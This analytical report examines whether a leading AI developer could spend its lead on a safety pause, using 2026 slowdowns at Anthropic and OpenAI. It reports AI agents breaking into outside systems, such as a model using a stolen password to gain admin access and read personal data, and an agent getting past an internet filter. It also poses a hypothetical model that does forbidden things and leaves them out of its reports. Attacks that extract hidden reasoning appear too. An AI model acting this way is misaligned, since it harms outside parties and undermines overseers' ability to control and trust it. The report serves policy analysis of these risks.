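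NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) similarly concludes that distillation significantly shortens Chinese companies' development time, and reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot apparently trained on a leading model's answers and released a competing model in less than eight weeks. A rival could easily do the same during a four-month pause.

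It is much harder to tell how many months a rival gains from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation was widely used. But the technique can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that nobody has independently verified the companies' counts, and that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation and good Chinese engineering. Even with data from Fable 5, Kimi K3 was about four months behind when it came out.

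If the leader stops pretraining but keeps selling its best model, a pause makes distillation somewhat more of a problem for it, because rivals have longer to learn from the same model and the leader doesn't release a better one in the meantime. Rivals can also use the model in their own research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments and to study model designs. This would matter far more near the threshold for automated research, because the leader would be selling its rivals the tool that was about to speed up its own work.

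Withholding the model removes most of this danger. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use, though it may have missed some. The US government briefly placed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, thought these would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. He expects weaker restrictions to fail. Grey-market sellers already profit from reselling Claude in China for as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official price, and some also sell records of their customers' conversations to developers as training data.

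Technical defences might allow a company to keep selling. The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is especially useful for training a rival, and OpenAI hides it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers in an internal test recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54 percent of the time, but from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards, only 0.2 percent. Rivals can still train on the visible answers, however, and they keep looking for new ways to extract the reasoning. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

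### Leaked methods and departing staff

A rival may only need to hear that an approach works, since that spares it months of testing approaches that don't. As Bowman pointed out, departing employees can remember a finding that fits into a few sentences. Improving security after a leak doesn't make the information secret again.

There is little public evidence of how many months rivals gain this way, but Anthropic evidently worries about it. In July 2026, it stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance see its full risk reports, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company has grown. It now has to show the full reports to at least 200 employees. The public version may also leave out details of Anthropic's training methods.

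A pause probably has little overall effect on leaks. A company that has stopped capabilities research makes fewer discoveries worth leaking. But it has to tell outside reviewers and officials more about its models, and some of the safety research it publishes may help rivals make theirs more capable. The leader can also study other developers' models during the pause and use what it learns when it resumes. Most Chinese developers publish their best models, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls DeepSeek's model revolutionary for how much it achieved with few chips.

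A pause would probably lead more researchers to leave. Those who mainly want to build more capable models may join a rival or start their own company. The leader would lose their skills, and some of the progress it had hoped to postpone would happen elsewhere. Karnofsky expects that if one developer paused alone, its competitors would find it easier to recruit.

The many AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would like the industry to be able to slow down, but they might still leave a company that pauses alone. The best way to keep capability researchers is probably to give them important safety work from the first week of the pause. Some may prefer that work, and a company that has shown it will pause may also find it easier to hire safety researchers.

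### Lost income

A company that stops only pretraining can keep selling its existing models, so its income may hardly fall until rivals release better ones. If it also withholds a finished model, it immediately gives up the income from that model. Either way, it has less to spend on chips, though the shortage may not affect its research until after the pause.

The think tank IFP's estimate for China implies that each doubling of computing power puts a developer a little over three months further ahead. A company with 10 percent less computing power than planned would therefore lose about two weeks of its lead. It would lose about six weeks with 25 percent less, and more than three months with half as much. A short fall in sales should do limited damage, but losing the confidence of investors could do much more, because the company may be relying on them to pay for most of its future chips.

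Chinese companies show that a developer can earn much less than its competitors without being years behind. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet their best models are only months behind. But they depend on American chips and learn from American models, while a company at the frontier has no better model to copy.

Withholding its best model protects a company's research lead but costs it income. For a four-month pause near the threshold for automated research, withholding is probably better, because losing the income would cut the company's lead by a few weeks, while access to the model could save rivals months. The company can reduce the loss by continuing to sell its older models. If it pauses earlier, when its best model would do little to help rivals' research, it has more reason to keep selling that model.

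### Do the least careful developers set the pace?

Even if the lead lasts, Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while others go on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose much of its influence.

This objection is stronger against a pause that outlasts the lead than against one that ends with it. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops completely. The best model in the world stays the same for four months, until the rival matches it, and nobody less careful is ahead during that time. If the leader then resumes and both companies advance at the same speed, the world reaches every later level of capability four months later than it otherwise would have. If the leader stays stopped for another two months, its rival moves ahead and those two months add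 no further delay. Anthropic's rule for a company in the lead allows it to resume before then, so the rule is compatible with the argument.

The argument also assumes that the rivals are less careful, that a company's influence depends on its rank, and that pausing doesn't change how rivals behave.

Whether rivals are less careful than the leader depends on who is closest behind. Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the most responsible frontier developers and considers most of the others clearly less responsible. He wrote this after OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had hacked outside companies during tests, so he wasn't setting a high standard. OpenAI and Anthropic also have about the same security rating. If one of these three leads and another is second, letting the second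 catch up may not make frontier development much less careful.

Developers that publish their weights are a greater concern, but the best of them are usually further behind, so most could not reach the leader's current level during a four-month pause. The companies most likely to catch up in that time are therefore probably not the least careful. Theft or very successful distillation could change that, which is another reason to secure the weights first.

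### Is a close second good enough?

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy spread to other companies while Anthropic wasn't in the lead, which is the best evidence that a developer can influence others without being first. A close second also has a model good enough for most safety research.

Anthropic's Mythos model is evidence that being near the frontier still matters. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper of the industry. Anthropic got this attention without releasing the model to the public, and while OpenAI led the public rankings. But a company with a much weaker model would have had nothing comparable to disclose.

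A company that uses up its lead and ends up level with its competitors, or slightly behind, would probably keep most of its influence over safety practices. It would lose the ability to delay frontier development by pausing, because a competitor could continue from the same point. That ability is a good reason to want a lead, but the company benefits from it only if it actually pauses.

### Could a pause change what others do?

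A pause might persuade others because a company that gives up income is more convincing than one that publishes a warning and continues as before. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it could have prompted action on the collective problem. Karnofsky expected competitors to speed up instead, at least in the political climate of early 2026.

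The events of that spring and summer support part of each view. The US government responded to Mythos with export controls, but these restricted Anthropic's own models, and it had lifted them by the end of June. It did less to protect American leads. Uren notes that when it promised in April to fight distillation, it committed only to exploring ways to punish the companies responsible. To avoid a dispute with Beijing, it also held off on adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. By November, however, it said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, The Straits Times reported.

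Companies can change course too. Axios reports that Altman discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. He also said that OpenAI had been forced to pause its own training after its agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He was reacting to an incident at his own company, and the government was reacting to a model's hacking ability, so neither case shows that a competitor's pause would be enough to make others follow. A company that wants others to follow should probably publish its evidence of danger when it announces the pause.

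### Keeping smaller-scale research going

A company can make its lead last longer by stopping only its large training runs. If smaller-scale research keeps progress at a third of its normal rate, a four-month lead lasts six months, because rivals moving at the normal rate close the gap by only two-thirds of a month each month. Capability researchers also have less reason to leave, and existing products continue to bring in money.

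Safety staff then have six months to work on an unchanged model, but the company accumulates two months' worth of research it hasn't yet used, so its next model will be a bigger step.

Anthropic's November delay is a pause of this kind. If the AI Futures Project is right that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, a company could pause this way with almost no risk to its lead, but the world would gain almost no time before dangerous AI arrived.

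## What happened when leading developers slowed down in 2026?

Anthropic's November delay was the latest of at least five slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Three followed incidents in which AI systems reached computers or websites they weren't supposed to. The other two, both at Anthropic, are closer to spending a lead, although it is unclear how much of a lead Anthropic had.

| Slowdown | What the company stopped | Length | What led to it |
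|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | About four months, February to June | The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August | A break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some security tests | Several weeks | Break-ins at outside organisations by Claude |
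| OpenAI, September | Most work with its most capable models, then the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | A model in training that got onto the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei |

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't offer one to the general public until June. Amodei gave these dates on 21 October in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, and conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

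Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported roughly 50 partners in April, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. They were to use the model to repair important software while Anthropic worked on stronger safeguards against hacking. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. The Next Web reported that it came first on all the main benchmarks and briefly put Anthropic well ahead in publicly available models. Three days later, US export controls led to a shutdown.

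The delay gave defenders a useful head start. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about six months after the partners' access became publicly known, so the partners had roughly that long to fix flaws before a comparable tool was widely available. They would have had less time if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone at once.

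Amodei says Anthropic partly sacrificed a "several-month model lead". This was probably a lead in products, since Anthropic's researchers could keep using Mythos. But the partners included Google, a direct competitor, so it had some access to the model before the public did.

The partners can confirm much of what Mythos could do, but probably not when Anthropic finished it or how far ahead it was. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz said he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger. He thought a false claim would quickly have backfired, because the company had published numerous bugs and won the cooperation of the largest technology firms. Big Technology asked whether talk of danger was cover for a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic didn't have enough chips to sell the model widely, waiting cost it less than Amodei suggests.

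Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches, the newsletter that later published *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### Two pauses after the summer break-ins

In July, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

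On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which prepares models for customers, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had already stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new, stricter controls, so it seems to have used the time mainly for containment.

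The pause had little visible effect on OpenAI's products, since GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. A training run that restarted on 28 August is very unlikely to have affected a model released the following week, so any loss would have shown up in a later model. OpenAI lost perhaps two weeks, or less if pretraining and other research continued. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in, but the public must rely on OpenAI's account of the pause's dates and extent.

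Anthropic also paused some AI training. On 30 July, it reported that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it discovered in a review of 141,000 evaluation runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were deliberately running without their normal safeguards against hacking as part of a test. An error by Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

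A month later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. It had stopped training in the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts its tasks, such as a simulated computer network. Anthropic also suspended some security tests of unreleased models.

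It was unusually specific about what its staff did instead. About 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Reassigned staff could return to their old jobs only after their team met set security criteria, so how long the interruption lasted depended at least partly on results.

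But Anthropic kept making more capable models. It finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The pause probably delayed some projects by a few weeks and others not at all.

There is some outside evidence of the behaviour that led to the pause. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. No outside body seems to have confirmed when Anthropic stopped the training or whether each team met its criteria before returning.

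### OpenAI stops again in September

On 20 September, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tools are the programs and websites a model can use to act. This pause appears much broader than the one in August, since it covered testing and internal use as well as training.

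The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both may have contributed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives the unauthorised internet access as the reason.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was still releasing other models, and had announced GPT-6 Sol only two days after the incident in the training run.

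OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it doesn't seem to have announced that it has. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and Sol by late November. This suggests that some of the work had resumed, because a developer can't responsibly sell a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without testing it, and customers use such models with tools. But OpenAI may have trained most of the model before 20 September, and the restrictions could still apply to models it hasn't released. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic who say that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell.

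Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to six weeks later than they would have got GPT-6.1. If training stopped for that whole time, OpenAI lost more of its lead than it did in August, but nobody outside the company can tell whether training stopped. The delay also hurt OpenAI commercially. Google and Anthropic each took first place in public rankings that autumn while OpenAI was still selling the September version of Astra.

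### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights before starting. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

A delay before pretraining is a good time for security work. The weights exist from the first day of the run, so an intruder can steal an unfinished model long before the company tests it. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research to similar clusters, to protect methods as well as weights.

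It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count alone is a poor measure of security, because one flaw that exposes the model weights matters more than thousands of minor ones. Amodei said that companies across the industry were finding flaws on a similar scale now that they use AI to search for them.

Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, so that attackers have fewer suppliers to tamper with. Claude is helping to write the replacements, which speeds up the work, but staff then have to check code written by a model that that software may later have to contain.

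Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already moved to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. To improve alignment, they are working on better pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Before Anthropic uses a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether people will still be able to monitor the resulting model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, must also approve a risk assessment before each more powerful training run.

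Smaller-scale research has continued, and the delay doesn't affect models that Anthropic had already trained. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos available only to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

#### The hold on new releases

Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. Amodei seems to have set no date for resuming releases, and this pause could be longer or shorter than the delay in pretraining.

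The hold repeats what Anthropic did with Mythos, and again the main cost is lost income. Outsiders will also find it harder to judge how far ahead the company is, because they won't be able to test its best models.

#### The 14-day wait

Amodei calls Anthropic's 14-day wait an experiment and hopes Congress will require 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor.

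Fourteen days is very short for that, because a first audit takes three weeks in the illustrative safety budget given earlier. Researchers could be using the new model for capabilities work a week before the audit finished. A wait of 70 days would leave time to audit the model, correct a fault and audit it again.

Repeated waits add up, though. If all three of the models that Anthropic finished between July and October had advanced the frontier, the rule would have kept the newest model out of capabilities research for a total of 42 days over about four months. Researchers could have used the previous model in the meantime, so the loss would have depended on how much better each new model was than the one before.

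Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or record which jobs use the new model. The essay does say an evaluator could judge whether a project counts as safety work, which is exempt.

#### What the prospectus had already disclosed

The delay had been public for five weeks when Amodei announced it. Anthropic disclosed in its public prospectus (Form S-1), filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the disclosure was among about 94 pages of risk factors. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

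The prospectus and the essay almost certainly describe the same delay, but they give slightly different reasons for it. The prospectus, as reported, mentions only the theft of weights and other intellectual property, while Amodei also cites alignment. Alignment may have become a reason later, or Anthropic's lawyers may have described only the part that mattered most to investors.

The prospectus also gave more detail about the incidents behind the summer pause. Four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version, was attempting an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models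 were trying to evade human oversight.

The date of the filing shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least two weeks before it announced, on 10 November, that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. So the announcement can't have caused the delay. Anthropic may still have expected to meet the threshold, because METR had been studying the company's rate of progress from the inside since 12 August.

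### What rivals did meanwhile

While Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing down in August, the gap between them may hardly have changed, since each gave up some reinforcement learning. Neither seems to have planned this. Any advantage would have gone to Google, xAI and the Chinese developers.

Google doesn't appear to have announced a comparable pause, although it had a similar incident. Google disclosed in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May, KTVU reported. The same month, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

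Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. According to Freedom Bunker, Chinese companies also published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on a lesser-known ranking, the Respan Index. But the best Chinese model trails the leaders by much more on the new Artificial Analysis index, so the Respan result doesn't show that the Chinese lag had disappeared.

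These releases don't show that rivals sped up because Anthropic had stopped. Google must have begun training the Gemini 4 models well before 26 October, when the delay became public. But nobody appears to have slowed down in response. OpenAI came closest on 30 November, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Tech Trenches points out that the essay includes no numerical threshold, timetable or body to enforce the limits.

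If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, rivals will have had a little over a month to react to Amodei's essay. A frontier pretraining run alone can take longer than that, so any effect of the delay on rivals' research may not show up in their products until well into 2027.

### Can anyone outside check a pause?

Tech Trenches makes the strongest case that the public can't check Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The newsletter still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus would put the company at legal risk.

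Other critics doubted Anthropic's motive. A post on X, which Freedom Bunker reproduces, claimed that the company had missed its schedule and presented this as restraint. The prospectus is weak evidence against that claim. It described the delay as a choice before November began, but managers often know in October that they will miss a November date, and a company can have several reasons for waiting. The critics offered no evidence of technical trouble, and Anthropic hasn't published anything that would rule it out.

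An inspector with access to Anthropic's computing records could check that no large pretraining run took place in December, because such runs need a great many chips for weeks or months. It is harder to check that one would otherwise have started in November, since a company that wanted credit for restraint could set an early date it never meant to keep. To guard against this, an evaluator would need to see the run's schedule and chip reservations before managers started to discuss a delay.

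Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have much the same access as employees, so the company may soon be able to provide this kind of evidence. METR's researchers studied the company with similar access for eleven weeks, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An embedded evaluator could publicly confirm a pause only if Anthropic let it publish the dates.

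Amodei has acknowledged the general problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his September remark that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In November, Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. Tech Trenches uses that sentence to criticize the 14-day wait, though Amodei was arguing for a law.

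### Which slowdowns spent a lead?

A company has to stop an agent that is attacking outsiders whether it is ahead or behind. The three pauses that followed incidents were responses to faults, and they would have made sense even for a company in last place. They still took time, and OpenAI may have lost some ground to Google as a result. But a company doing the minimum would resume as soon as it had fixed the fault, while one using its lead for safety would stay paused for as long as the lead allowed, looking for undiscovered problems.

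Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos because of what the model could do. This was the longest of the five slowdowns whose length is known. It delayed customers' access but probably did little to delay the development of more capable models.

The November delay fits the proposal best. Anthropic postponed work on a more capable model for six weeks, though no incident forced it to, and moved staff to security and alignment. The delay equals 43 percent of the 14-week median lead between American developers, or 29 percent if continuing research reduces the lost time to four weeks, as in the earlier example. WPXI reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" for this reason, and he is right by this measure.

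It is less certain whether Anthropic had a lead to spend. In September, OpenAI's best model was about level with Anthropic's, and by early November Google's public models had moved ahead of both companies'. Fable 5.2 put Anthropic first on one index on 9 November, two weeks after the prospectus disclosed the delay. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been further ahead, but it would have had to guess how capable its rivals' unreleased models were, so it may have delayed without knowing whether it was in first place.

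## Would a company in the lead actually stop?

Anthropic's November delay came before a training run had begun and involved no disputed test result. Managers would probably face a harder choice near the threshold for automated AI research, because they would already have a model, unclear evidence about its aims, and a lead that shrank every week they paused.

### A two-month lead and an unclear audit

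Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. It stops pretraining and research on more capable models for three weeks to audit its newest model. In a few of several hundred realistic tasks, the model does something it was told not to do and leaves this out of its report. Some auditors think the model is hiding its aims, while others think it made the kind of careless mistake that models often make.

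Before the audit, everyone thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model's aims were seriously wrong. The new estimate depends on how each auditor reads the result.

| Reading of the result | Chance that the model's aims are seriously wrong |
|---|---|
| A model with bad aims is twice as likely to behave like this | 46% |
| It is equally likely either way | 30% |
| A model with bad aims is half as likely to behave like this, because it would have hidden its tracks better | 18% |

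If the managers think a rival's model would have a 30 percent chance of bad aims, the first reading gives them a reason to stop and the third gives them a reason to continue, and they could prefer the third without being dishonest.

The company has about six weeks of its lead left. In the illustrative safety budget given earlier, finding the cause of a fault, retraining the model and auditing it again takes seven weeks. The rival would catch up about a week before the company knew whether the fix had worked, or three weeks before if managers first spent two weeks arguing. They could protect the lead by resuming research while they argued, but staff might then build a more capable model with the same fault. In practice, a company that waits for better evidence is likely to continue its research in the meantime.

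Managers who carry on may also learn the wrong lesson from the outcome. Suppose the 46 percent estimate is right, but only one in ten models with bad aims does visible harm before the company replaces it. Carrying on will then look like the right decision about 95 percent of the time. What the company gives up by pausing is obvious immediately, and if the second audit finds nothing, people will say that the company wasted its lead.

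### Money and the stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. The company sold about $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

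The people who would decide whether to pause own a lot of those shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, including certain options, and similar numbers for the other six founders. At the offer price, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 10 percent fall would cost him about $2 billion on paper. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. That reduces his personal loss to about $400 million. Employees with much smaller holdings might worry more, because the shares could be most of their savings.

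Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote down a pause, because together they have 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters and a company controlled by the founders has the other 50.1 percent. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This lets them legally accept a loss for the sake of safety, but doesn't specify when they should. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions against its financial interests, even in the long term.

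Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and make its shares less attractive to new staff. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public benefit status.

The listing also made a pause easier to afford. Anthropic raised about $107 billion from the listing and a private share sale at the same time. That is more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, which Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) puts at $33.24 billion. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* puts Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion, about seven times what it raised. If most of that is for computing power that Anthropic must pay for even when it isn't training new models, a long pause would be hard to sustain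 without strong sales.

Some customers would leave once a rival released a better model, though a few might prefer a cautious supplier. Amodei says that responsible practices help a company attract recruits and sometimes customers.

### What the share price can tell us

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares were at one point up 8 percent at $99, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. So investors didn't punish the company that day, although the usual argument about market pressure predicts that they would.

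This is weak evidence that they approved. The shares joined a group of widely followed MSCI indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track those indexes have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the company. The price was also already recovering. It had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). An 8 percent rise to $99 implies a previous close of about $92, which is 24 percent above that low. By 3 December the price had reached $121, but Nasdaq announced that day that the company would join another major index.

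The prospectus had also disclosed the delay, so buyers could take it into account from the start. The price might react very differently to an unexpected four-month stop, particularly if Anthropic also withdrew its best model from sale.

### Who could start a pause, or keep one going?

Anthropic's most unusual check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is intended to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but it can't dismiss Amodei or order a training run to stop. To get a pause that the managers opposed, the trustees would have to persuade the existing directors or replace enough of them, and the board would then have to overrule or replace Amodei. If that took a month, the company in the example would have about two weeks of its lead left.

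The board can act faster because it can give the managers orders. The members of its safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). But directors get most of their information from the managers. In the example, the directors might see only a summary that put the risk at 30 percent and never learn that some auditors had put it at 46 percent.

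| Who | Power to start a pause | Power to prolong one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Can refuse to approve the risk assessment for a more powerful training run | Can keep refusing | Is an executive of the company |
| Board | Can order managers to stop | Can refuse to let them resume | Relies on managers for information |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can replace a majority of directors | Can do the same if the board wants to resume too soon | Slow compared with a lead of a few weeks |
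| Outside evaluators | Can warn the company, but not stop it | Can report that a fault remains | Need the company's permission to publish much of their evidence |
| Employees | Can object, refuse to do the work, speak out or leave | The same | The most worried may leave first |
| Public shareholders | None | None | Can sell, which mostly discourages a pause |

The founders' votes help them maintain a pause that investors oppose, but also help them resist investors who want more caution. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors. So if the founders want to continue development, only the trust and the directors it elects have the formal power to overrule them.

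### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Employees have no formal power over a pause, but they know things that trustees and investors don't. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that his announcement on X had more than 115 million views by the next day.

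Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so his statement is hard to see as an attempt to make money.

He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in its oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His account is useful evidence of how people at Anthropic reason, though he reported no case of the company ignoring a warning.

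Coxon says many people at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them well but think they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his posts, in which he calls it arrogant for a private company to take such a gamble. He was optimistic about coordination and thought that warnings like the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American developers more feasible. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

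Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls the situation a trap in which everyone believes in the danger but nobody believes they can stop alone. This slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic delayed its next model on its own less than three months later. But no public evidence shows that Coxon's resignation caused the delay.

A resignation can also make a pause less likely, because it removes someone who would have argued for one. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 pretraining researchers would refuse to continue after an unclear audit. If ten of them have already left in protest, only 11 percent of the remaining researchers would refuse. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job, so he will still be there to argue if the company ever has to decide about an unclear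 audit.

Other staff may favour stopping too, but the evidence is weaker than the number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggests. The letter, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow" but doesn't call for a change of pace now, so someone could sign it and still oppose a pause by their own employer.

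### "We will be the careful leader"

Critics object that any company can argue that a careful developer should reach dangerous capabilities first, and claim to be that developer. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong, but all three have a reason to race.

The argument also sets no point at which a company should stop. Under it, a company that is behind has to catch up before it can influence anyone, and one that is level with its rivals needs a lead before it can pause. With a two-week lead, the company can say that two weeks is too short to be useful, and with a nine-month lead it can say that there is plenty of time to pause later. Meanwhile, its efforts to get ahead make its rivals hurry, as Amodei acknowledges. He writes that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards safer practices, but that being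 ahead also accelerates the field.

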